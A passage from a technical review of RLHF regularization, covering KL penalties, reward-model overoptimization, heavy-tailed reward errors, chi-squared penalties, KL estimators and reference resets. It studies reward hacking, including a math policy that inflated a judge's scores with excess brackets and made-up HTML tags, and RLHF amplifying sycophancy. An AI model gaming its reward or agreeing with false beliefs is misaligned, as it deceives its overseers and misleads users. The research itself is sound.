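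These results call for caution, partly because the penalty had more chances to do well than the unregularized run. The researchers tried five coefficients for each of the two smaller models and two for the largest. Results also varied widely between repetitions. When the researchers repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including new reward models, the win rate with a KL penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%. They also compared the best policies found with each method, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal divergence.

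The training algorithms may explain part of the disagreement. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, so PPO-style clipping, which restrains repeated updates on the same batch, had no effect. Their unregularized runs therefore lacked the indirect limit that Gao and colleagues suspected was helping in their own runs. Neither paper tests this explanation, but an explicit penalty may add less when the algorithm already restrains the policy.

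Gradient regularization, the best method in the table, has no KL term. It penalizes the size of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, which steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy would greatly reduce the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that sharp peaks are often errors in the reward model, though they acknowledge that the method would not work against a broad region of mistaken scores. In a separate experiment on summaries with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, they found that periodically resetting the reference model produced a higher gold score than any fixed coefficient they tried. These results agree with Dai and colleagues' finding that the path a policy takes affects how much true quality it gains.

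### When the judge is easy to fool

The same paper includes a starker case, in which a language model replaced the trained reward model as judge. The policies solved grade-school math problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that could see the correct answer graded their solutions from 1 to 5. True accuracy was easy to measure because the problems have known answers.

Training with a KL penalty raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 37.5% to 55.5%, while training without regularization lowered it to 1.9%. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy benefited less from the penalty, reaching 24.2% with it and 20.7% without it. When the smaller policy was trained without regularization, its accuracy peaked early while the judge's scores kept rising, and it produced excess brackets and made-up HTML tags that wrongly raised those scores.

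These are accuracies at the end of training, so the penalty's benefit to the larger policy fits the early-stopping account well. It also shows that an early-stopping effect can help a lot when nobody is measuring true quality during the run. When a rule checked the answers instead of a reward model, the penalty gave no benefit. The larger policy reached 72.4% accuracy with the penalty and 72.9% without it, and the smaller one reached 44.2% with it and 52.1% without it. The penalty's benefit therefore depended on whether the reward had weaknesses to exploit.

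### Retraining the reward model

Retraining the reward model on new comparisons of the policy's current responses, as Ziegler and colleagues did, attacks the problem at its source. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and suppose that a and b stay the same and the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k) × (a − b × ln(d/k)), and the total is

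gold score = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

The gain from k rounds over a single round is b × d × ln k. A second round adds 0.69 × b × d, a third adds 0.41 × b × d and a fourth adds 0.29 × b × d, so the returns diminish. The formula can't hold for very large k, because it would imply unlimited improvement.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. When each round restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model, the score stayed positive by the fourth round even at high divergence, however the old and new comparisons were combined. Training the proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked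 best. Gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

The diminishing returns match the estimate, but the experiment doesn't confirm the reasoning behind it. Gao and colleagues assumed that each round continues from the last policy. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, continuing from the last policy did worst, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A policy that had already overoptimized was hard to repair, even with a better reward model. Restarting from the supervised fine-tuned model each time was the most robust choice. One likely reason continuing did worst is that the first round ran for 6,000 steps and went far past the peak, whereas Gao and colleagues assumed short steps with fresh data after each.

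Wolf and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.0001 throughout, so a divergence of 200 nats lowered the policy's reward by only 0.02. A penalty that small could hardly have restrained the policy, and the improvement between rounds must have come almost entirely from the better reward models. These raised the gold score at the same divergence, which Gao and colleagues couldn't do by changing the coefficient.

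None of these experiments had people judge the policies. Dai and colleagues note that a model's judgments are more consistent than human ones, so real users might notice a decline at a different point.

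## When can a KL penalty guarantee a good result from a flawed reward?

Whether a KL penalty protects against a flawed reward model depends on the kind of error the model makes. To see this, write the proxy reward of a response as

U = V + X

where V is the response's true utility and X is the reward model's error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that much depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

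### Rare but enormous errors

A random quantity has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Formally, e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive s. A tail that shrinks like 1/x³ is heavy, while exponential and normal distributions have light tails.

Suppose the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then achieves any expected reward, however high, with any positive KL divergence, however small. To construct one, pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses average more than t, so they contribute at least c to the expected reward. The divergence is roughly

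(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

With a heavy tail, −ln P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The table compares a power-law tail, P(U > t) = 1/t³, with an exponential tail, P(U > t) = e^(−t), using c = 10. The reference model's mean reward is 1.5 with the power-law tail and 1 with the exponential tail.

| Threshold t | New probability above t | Power law: mean reward | Power law: KL (nats) | Exponential: mean reward | Exponential: KL (nats) |
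|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 | 11.0 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 11.0 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

With the power law, the KL divergence needed to gain 15 points approaches zero as the threshold t grows. If the probability of exceeding t is raised to 1/t^0.8 instead of 10/t, the mean reward grows without limit while the divergence still approaches zero. At a threshold of ten billion, the mean reward is about 150 and the divergence is 0.0000005 nats.

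Utility hardly changes. If V is normal with standard deviation 1 under the reference model, utility can rise by at most √(2σ² × KL), which is 0.024 in the last row of the table. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A heavy tail also makes the partition function Z infinite at every β, so the formula for the target distribution fails and the objective has no maximum. A cap on response length keeps Z finite, but Kwa and colleagues still treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to those values.

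### Errors with light tails

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that the target's expected utility grows without bound as β approaches zero if utility and error are independent under the reference model, both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit.

Independence gives a shorter argument than their proof, which splits responses at the median reward. The target multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't affect how V is distributed. Utility therefore has the same distribution as it would with a perfect reward model and the same β.

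Suppose V and X are normal with means of 0 and variances of 1 and 4. The target's mean utility is 1/β and its mean error is 4/β. At β = 1, the proxy reward rises by 5, utility rises by 1, and the KL divergence is 2.5 nats. A perfect reward model would raise utility by 2.24 at the same divergence.

The limit also requires Z to stay finite at every β, which is stricter than the usual definition of a light tail. Normal tails meet this condition, but the exponential tail in the table does not, because Z becomes infinite once β falls to 1.

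Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast between heavy and light tails when, instead of using a KL penalty, they keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions, if the error is independent and heavy-tailed, average utility returns to the reference model's level as the threshold rises, because a very high score almost always comes from one extreme error. Average utility instead grows without bound when the independent error is light-tailed.

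Independence between the error and the utility V matters even when the reward model is right on average at every level of utility. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A score above 6 is over a million times as likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error as from an excellent response. Kwa and colleagues state that average utility tends to 0 as the threshold rises. A direct calculation gives 1, but in either case average utility does not grow without limit.

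### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The Llama text is the more relevant test because a reference model doesn't write random tokens.

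Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats but would gain less than 0.03 in expected reward. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the reference model's responses.

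This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, though it isn't conclusive. The tests measure the tail of the reward, and a light-tailed reward usually but not always implies light-tailed error. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

Catastrophic Goodhart isn't inevitable with heavy tails. The theorem shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but other policies also earn high rewards, so the outcome depends on training. Bounding the reward rules out unlimited gains, but it can distort the goal if true utility is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

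Independent light-tailed errors also wouldn't explain the measured decline in gold scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility are dependent, so that the features which inflate a score also make the response worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for RLHF's success.

### An adversary who changes the rewards

A KL penalty does provide a guarantee when errors in the reward are limited in size. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, interpret the regularized objective as a game against an imagined opponent who changes the rewards. They write the penalty's weight as 1/β and call KL(π ‖ π_ref) the forward divergence, both the reverse of the conventions used here.

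Let Δ(y) be the amount the adversary subtracts from the reward of response y. With a KL penalty, the adversary may choose any Δ for which the reference model's average of exp(Δ/β) is at most 1. The most damaging choice is

Δ(y) = β × ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

This equals the KL penalty when averaged over the policy's responses. The regularized objective is therefore the policy's expected reward after the worst change the adversary can make, and the expected reward is at least as high after any other permitted change.

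In the example with responses A and B, the target at β = 1 answers A 80.3% of the time. The adversary lowers A's reward from 1 to 0.71 and raises B's from 0 to 0.71. These rewards are equal because the target is defined by equal net rewards, so moving probability between A and B doesn't change the policy's expected reward.

The adversary can't overstate one reward and leave the rest correct, because the average of exp(Δ/β) would exceed 1. The inequality behind the game still gives a bound for such errors:

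expected utility ≥ J(π) − β × ln[average over π_ref of exp(X/β)]

where J(π) is the regularized objective computed with the proxy reward. Heavy-tailed errors make the last term infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The next table applies the bound to the four responses with reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01 and proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4. Suppose response 4 has a true utility of 0 and the other proxy rewards are correct. The reference model's expected utility is then 0.53.

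| β | Regularized objective | Guaranteed utility | Target's actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 2.85 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

At β = 1, the bound guarantees an improvement over the reference model despite the error. At β = 0.5, the target is worse than the reference model, even though it scores higher on the regularized objective. In practice, a developer can't calculate the guarantee because it depends on the unknown errors.

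### Rewards that are uncertain

A developer who can estimate the uncertainty of each reward could use that estimate in the target. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) replace the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards, then ask what single score should enter the usual formula.

Under the Bayesian reading of the target, exp(r/β) is a likelihood, so the natural step is to average it over the possible rewards. If the reward is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result is equivalent to a reward of

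μ + σ²/(2β)

Uncertainty therefore raises the effective reward, which is undesirable when the main concern is errors in the reward model. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and have the same mean reward, but one has a standard deviation of 2 and the other 0.5. The target makes the more uncertain response 6.5 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and about 1,800 times as likely at β = 0.5.

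Hahami and colleagues get the opposite correction from an adversary who changes the distribution of each reward. The adversary lowers the average reward but pays β times the KL divergence from the original distribution. The effective reward is then −β × ln(average of exp(−r/β)), which for a normal distribution is

μ − σ²/(2β)

This formula connects three existing rules for combining the scores of several reward models. Taking the mean corresponds to a very large β, and taking the lowest score corresponds to a β near zero. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean matches the formula exactly when the scores are normally distributed.

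For other distributions, the variance rule can be far too cautious. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 4 and two score it at 0, for a mean of 3.2. At β = 1, the exact pessimistic reward is 1.54 and the variance rule gives 1.78. At β = 0.25, the exact value is 0.40, but the variance rule gives −2.49, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

Pessimism helps only if the estimated uncertainty tracks the actual errors. An ordinary reward model gives no uncertainty estimate, and the members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly, with a typical error of 71% for five models. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues also use the same β for the policy's penalty and the adversary's penalty.

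### A bias that optimization amplifies

Some errors are neither rare nor uncertain. If labelers consistently prefer responses that agree with a user's false belief, a reward model that accurately predicts their choices learns that preference. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training then makes a language model more sycophantic. Their β is an inverse temperature, the reciprocal of the KL coefficient. The formulas below use β for the KL coefficient, so their β becomes 1/β.

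Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ the average over its correcting responses. The target's probability of agreeing differs from the reference model's by

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. Because of the factor p × (1 − p), the change is small when the reference model almost always agrees or almost always corrects, unless the reward strongly favors the rarer answer.

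With a strong penalty, whether the target agrees more or less often than the reference model depends on which group of responses has the higher average reward. With a weaker penalty, a few very high rewards can reverse the direction. Suppose the reference model agrees 30% of the time (p = 30%) and every correction has a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing responses have a reward of 0, but the tenth is flattering enough to get 4. Agreeing responses average only 0.4, and at β = 4 the target agrees 28% of the time, slightly less often than the reference model. It agrees 50% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 0.5.

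Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward to the labelers. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, agreement has the higher average reward exactly when labelers' log-odds of preferring it to correction are positive on average. Winning a majority of votes isn't enough. For example, if labelers prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in 90% of pairs and correction by 99 to 1 in the rest, agreement wins 54% of comparisons but has the lower average reward.

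To see how often rewards favor agreement, researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the model was told to agree or correct, the percentages may differ for responses it would write without those instructions.

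Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts β × ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing responses when this amount is positive. In the example at β = 1, the deduction is 0.85 and returns agreement to 30%. The corrected target has the smallest KL divergence from the uncorrected target of any policy that agrees no more often than the reference model. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a policy trained against that detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the correction in training.

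### Penalizing the probability ratio

Several researchers argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure of how far a reward model's accuracy extends. Their alternative is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of probabilities instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y from π of [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − 1

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use it to bound the effect of reward errors on a policy. If the comparisons come from the reference model, then

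|average error under π| ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error under π_ref

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example where response 4 is overrated by 4 points, the root-mean-square error under the reference model is 0.4. At β = 1, the target's √(1 + χ²) is 2.2, so the bound is 0.88 and the actual average error is 0.76. At β = 0.25, the bound and the actual error are both about 3.98.

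A small KL divergence does not guarantee this. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence, but it raises √(1 + χ²) to about 10. In the power-law table, KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats while chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to 100 million. A chi-squared penalty would therefore rule out those policies. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound requires the errors to have finite variance, which many heavy-tailed distributions have.

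With a penalty of (β/2) × χ², the target's probability ratio grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially:

π(y) / π_ref(y) = 1 + (r(y) − c)/β, or 0 if this is negative

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table compares the two penalties at coefficients that give the same expected proxy reward.

| Penalty | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Proxy reward | Utility if response 4 is worth 0 | Utility if response 3 is worth 0 |
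|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.848 | 15.0% | 20.3% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 2.06 | 0.94 | 1.32 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.25 | 0% | 20.0% | 67.2% | 12.8% | 2.06 | 1.54 | 0.71 |

The chi-squared penalty does better when the reward model overrates the rare response and worse when it overrates the more common one. Its advantage therefore depends on the reward model making larger errors where the reference model supplied less data. Larger errors are plausible for unfamiliar text, but a bias toward agreement can affect common responses too.

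Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) build a training method, χPO, on this idea in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. χPO replaces DPO's log-ratio, ln(π/π_ref), with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref), which corresponds to using both the χ² and KL penalties. The KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, so DPO's derivation still works.

One example shows why no KL coefficient may be good enough. A safe response has a reference probability of 50% and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and a common response has a reward of 0. The dataset may contain neither rare response, so the reward model can confuse the two. If each has a reference probability of 0.05%, the KL target produces the safe response at most 94% of the time, whatever the value of β. A small β puts too much probability on the rare response whose true reward is 0, while a large β leaves too much on the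 common one. A chi-squared target with β = 0.032 produces the safe response 99% of the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's shortfall against any comparison policy shrinks in proportion to √(C/n). Here n is the number of preference comparisons in the data, and C is 1 plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. With enough of these comparisons, the learned policy therefore performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover others badly. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, comparisons sampled from the reference model, bounded rewards and a network that can represent the target.

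The guarantee also requires many comparisons, because its error bound contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true rewards. For a range of 4, this factor is about 3,000, and offsetting it would take about 9 million times as many comparisons. Huang and colleagues attribute the factor to the Bradley–Terry model and note that earlier guarantees contain it too. The best β depends on unknown quantities, and they don't know how to choose it from data.

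Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a chi-squared penalty from a different assumption. They suppose that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ on the reference model's responses. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference model, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

A standardized proxy equals ρ times the standardized true reward plus an uncorrelated part with variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. At a chi-squared divergence of χ², a policy can gain at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²) from the uncorrelated part. If ρ is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation at a divergence of 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. For the same proxy gain at a divergence of 4, the lower bound on the change in true reward is −0.25 standard deviations,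 so an improvement is no longer guaranteed. Estimating ρ requires some measurements of the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the KL and chi-squared penalties in RLHF, using a larger reward model's score as the true reward. They ran five random seeds and chose the best coefficient for each penalty. The median true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with KL, 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 with no penalty. The chi-squared penalty's advantage over KL was small compared with the benefit of using either one, but its results varied less across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.27 for KL.

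## Does training reach the target distribution?

The target π* is the best policy under the regularized objective, but training may not find it. Several features of real training keep a policy away from it:

- Training stops after a finite number of steps, often a few hundred or a few thousand.
- The policy learns only from responses it samples itself, so a good response that it never writes has no effect on the updates.
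- One set of parameters serves every prompt, so the policy may be unable to match every prompt's target at once.
- PPO's clipping limits the size of each update.
- The algorithm estimates the KL penalty from samples, and some common estimates steer the policy toward a different distribution.

More steps would help with an unfinished run. They can't correct a penalty that pulls in the wrong direction.

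### Measuring the distance

Rearranging the earlier expression for the objective gives a policy's distance from the target:

KL(π ‖ π*) = ln Z − J(π)/β

Samples from the policy are enough to estimate J(π). Z is harder to estimate because it is an average over the reference model's responses, and a few rare responses with high rewards can account for nearly all of it.

In the four-response example from earlier sections, with β = 0.25, if the policy has never discovered response 4 but matches the target's proportions among the other three, its true distance from the target is 5.33 nats. A developer who estimates Z from 100 reference samples has a 37% chance of missing response 4 as well, and would then typically estimate the distance at about 0.01 nats.

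Another check is whether all responses have the same net reward, as they do under π*. The policy in this example passes, because responses 1 to 3 all have a net reward of 1.52. Unequal net rewards prove that a policy differs from π*, but a policy can still differ from π* when all its own samples have equal net rewards.

Resampling partial responses, as Agentic Monte Carlo does, can also yield an estimate of Z. With limited samples, the accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the method predicts which partial responses lead to high rewards. The experiments below instead measure task accuracy, reward, entropy or divergence from the reference model, so they give only indirect evidence about the distance to π*.

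### Three estimates of the KL divergence

Let w = π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x) for a response y sampled from the policy. Three estimates of KL(π ‖ π_ref) are in common use:

- K1 = −ln w
- K2 = (ln w)² / 2
- K3 = w − 1 − ln w

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence, and K3 is K1 plus w − 1. Since w averages 1 over the policy's responses, the added term averages zero, so K3 has the same average as K1. K2 is biased and is close to the true KL divergence only when the two models are similar.

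K3 is never negative, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, say that practitioners often prefer it because it varies less from sample to sample. But K3 can also vary more than K1. Suppose the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The standard deviation is then 0.46 for K3 and 0.54 for K1. If the policy's probability of B falls to 0.001, the standard deviation rises to 12.4 for K3 and falls to 0.21 for K1, because a single sample of B gives a K3 estimate of 393.

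### From an estimate to a gradient

An accurate estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee a correct update. The policy's parameters affect both the value of an estimate K and which responses the policy samples, so the gradient has two parts:

gradient of the average of K = average of [gradient of K] + average of [K × gradient of ln π]

Training software can't differentiate through sampling, so if a developer adds β × K to the loss, the software computes only the first average. If the developer instead subtracts β × K from the reward, the algorithm computes only the second. PPO-based RLHF traditionally puts the penalty in the reward, while GRPO popularized putting it in the loss.

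The gradient of ln π averages zero over the policy's samples, because the probabilities always sum to 1. The effect of each estimate in the loss follows from this:

- The gradient of K1 is the gradient of ln π, which averages zero. K1 in the loss therefore applies no penalty and only adds noise.
- The gradient of K2 is ln(π/π_ref) × the gradient of ln π. Its average is exactly the gradient of reverse KL, even though K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence.
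- The gradient of K3 is (1 − w) × the gradient of ln π. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and the factor w turns an average over the policy's responses into one over the reference model's. The result is the gradient of forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

Placing K1 in the reward gives the average of ln(π/π_ref) × the gradient of ln π, which is again the exact reverse-KL gradient. The table shows every combination for A and B, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 under the reference model and 0.9 and 0.1 under the policy. The last two columns show the average pull on the logit of A relative to B. A positive number moves the policy back toward the reference model, and the correct value for reverse KL is 0.16.

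| Estimate | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Pull when in the loss | Pull when in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.41 | −1.39 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| K2 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| K3 | 0.07 | 1.61 | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.14 |

Using K2 or K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference model in this example, where the policy already produces B too rarely. K1 is negative for B, which makes B more likely again, but K2 and K3 are large and positive, which makes B even less likely. For K3, the resulting update equals the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, and the two nearly cancel when the policy is close to the reference.

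A K3 term in the loss does restrain the policy, but it moves the policy toward the forward-KL target rather than the standard one. With rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B and β = 0.1, the standard target gives B a probability of 0.003%, while the forward-KL target gives it 3.8%. A developer who reuses a coefficient in another implementation may therefore change the target probability of some responses by a factor of more than a thousand.

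These results treat a response as a single choice. Implementations usually sum per-token estimates instead, and when that sum is in the loss, its gradient omits the effect of early tokens on the divergence at later positions. Token-level K2 in the loss therefore gives only part of the reverse-KL gradient. Shah and colleagues show that token-level K3 in the loss gives the forward-KL gradient at each position, averaged over prefixes sampled from the policy rather than from the reference model. Putting the sum of log-ratios in the reward includes the effect on later positions, provided that each token receives credit for the penalties after it.

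### What the placement does in practice

Shah and colleagues credit Tang and Munos (2025) with identifying several of these biases in theory, and tested how they affect training. They began with a model of binary sequences, simple enough that they could compute the true gradient. Only using K1 in the reward kept the bias low, and using K3 there gave the largest bias.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, at coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Every response came from the current policy.

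| Placement | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several coefficients |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

Using the K1 estimator in the loss should have the same effect as training without a KL penalty, and in the stable runs it did. Shah and colleagues suspect that the estimator's noise caused the failures in the unstable runs.

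Of the two stable placements, K1 in the reward produced more accurate models than K3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were higher by 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, in relative terms. Llama's were higher by 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Shah and colleagues also tested putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient for either K1 or K3. Both versions outperformed K3 in the loss alone.

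The comparison is imperfect because the same β doesn't regularize every method equally strongly. In the A and B example, K3 in the loss produces a pull almost twice as strong as the correct gradient. Higher coefficients lowered accuracy in these experiments, so K3 may have done worse partly because it restrained the policy more. The policies trained with it had higher entropy and a smaller forward-KL divergence from the reference model. Shah and colleagues say these measurements don't directly explain the difference in accuracy, and a comparison at equal divergence would be more informative.

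Higher accuracy also isn't evidence of reaching π*, since training with no penalty did best in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code. The results support using K1 in the reward when a developer wants the standard objective, but they don't show that this objective is the right one for these tasks.

Large training runs often save time by generating responses with a slightly outdated copy of the policy, and then none of the four placements gives the exact gradient. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilized such runs that were unstable without a penalty, so a penalty can be useful even when its gradient is wrong.

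### Clipping the estimate

Because a rare response can have an extreme log-ratio, some implementations clip the log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ. Tang and colleagues, whose bound on reward errors appeared in the previous section, also analyze this practice. Clipping reduces sampling noise but changes the objective by up to

β × average amount by which |ln(π/π_ref)| exceeds τ

Collecting more samples doesn't shrink this error, because it is a change in what the algorithm measures.

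Clipping the penalty can remove its protection against collapse. In the four-response example at β = 1, a policy that always gives response 4 has a log-ratio of 4.61 and an objective value of −0.61, compared with 1.05 for the target. With τ = 2, the penalty for response 4 is capped at 2, so the collapsed policy scores 2.00, higher than the original target's 1.23.

Tang and colleagues derive a clipping threshold, τ, that balances noise against bias in their error bound. The fraction of responses it clips depends on the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt. With 8 responses per prompt and 95% confidence, it clips about 13% of responses for 1,000 prompts and about 4% for 10,000. This threshold minimizes a worst-case bound on the error in evaluating a given policy. It doesn't account for the fact that training will favor policies for which clipping hides the penalty, as in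 the example, so it may be a poor choice for the training objective.

### Resetting the reference model

With reference resets, the algorithm periodically replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy and continues. If each round reaches its own target, the first multiplies the original reference probabilities by exp(r/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds

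π_k(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(k × r(x, y) / β)

After k rounds with resets, the target is the same as for a single round with a coefficient of β/k. In the A and B example, two rounds at β = 1 take A from 60% to 80.3% and then to 91.7%, the same result as one round at β = 0.5. Resets therefore weaken the penalty for moving away from the original model, and an unlimited number of resets would remove it.

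If training always reached its target, resets would just be an indirect way to lower β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries, using the gold reward model described earlier to measure true quality. The table shows the share of summaries that the gold model scored higher than the reference summaries.

| Model | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
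| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 percentage points for three of the four models but made little difference to DPO. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that DPO doesn't benefit because it has no separate reward model, and so no reward model errors that resets could help it avoid.

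A closer comparison used two runs of the smallest Pythia model, one with a coefficient of 0.06 and no resets, the other with a coefficient of 0.3 and resets every 200 steps. Five rounds at 0.3 have the same target as one round at 0.06. At step 1,200, about where the targets should coincide, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i, which gives the same sequence of targets as resets. This schedule beat a fixed coefficient but did not beat resets.

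A target distribution has only one expected gold reward, so if two procedures share a target but end with different gold rewards, at least one did not reach it. The experiments therefore suggest that the path of training affected the result, and that proxy reward alone couldn't reveal the difference.

The argument assumes that the targets are equal, which is doubtful here. Ackermann and colleagues placed the penalty in the loss and used their software library's default estimate. If that estimate was K3, as is usual for GRPO, the penalty followed forward KL, and the formula for k rounds doesn't hold. In the A and B example, two forward-KL rounds at β = 1 end with A at 88.0%, while one round at β = 0.5 ends at 85.2%. In that case, some of the benefit could come from a different target. The proxy rewards were similar, so this is less likely to explain the whole gap, but repeating the experiment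 with K1 in the reward would be a cleaner test.

### Steering the path with gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the success of resets to the sharpness of the optimum. The gradient's size jumped after each reset, then declined, and kept declining after the reward had leveled off. The largest drop in reward after small random changes to the policy's parameters shrank along with it. The reward model's loss on comparisons of the policy's current responses also fell, so the reward model was becoming more accurate on the text the policy now wrote.

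Their theory links these observations. A small gradient favors regions where changing the parameters barely affects the reward. There, the policy is less likely to produce pairs of similar responses with very different scores. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, large score differences between them must be errors in the reward model. The proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy is normally distributed. Text doesn't satisfy this, so the theory is better read as motivation for the experiments. The gradient also shrinks whenever training converges, so its decline doesn't by itself show that sharpness caused the errors.

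Gradient regularization pursues the same effect directly. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, g₁, moves the parameters slightly along it by a factor ε, and computes a second gradient, g₂, on the same responses. It then updates the model with

g₁ + γ × (g₂ − g₁) / ε

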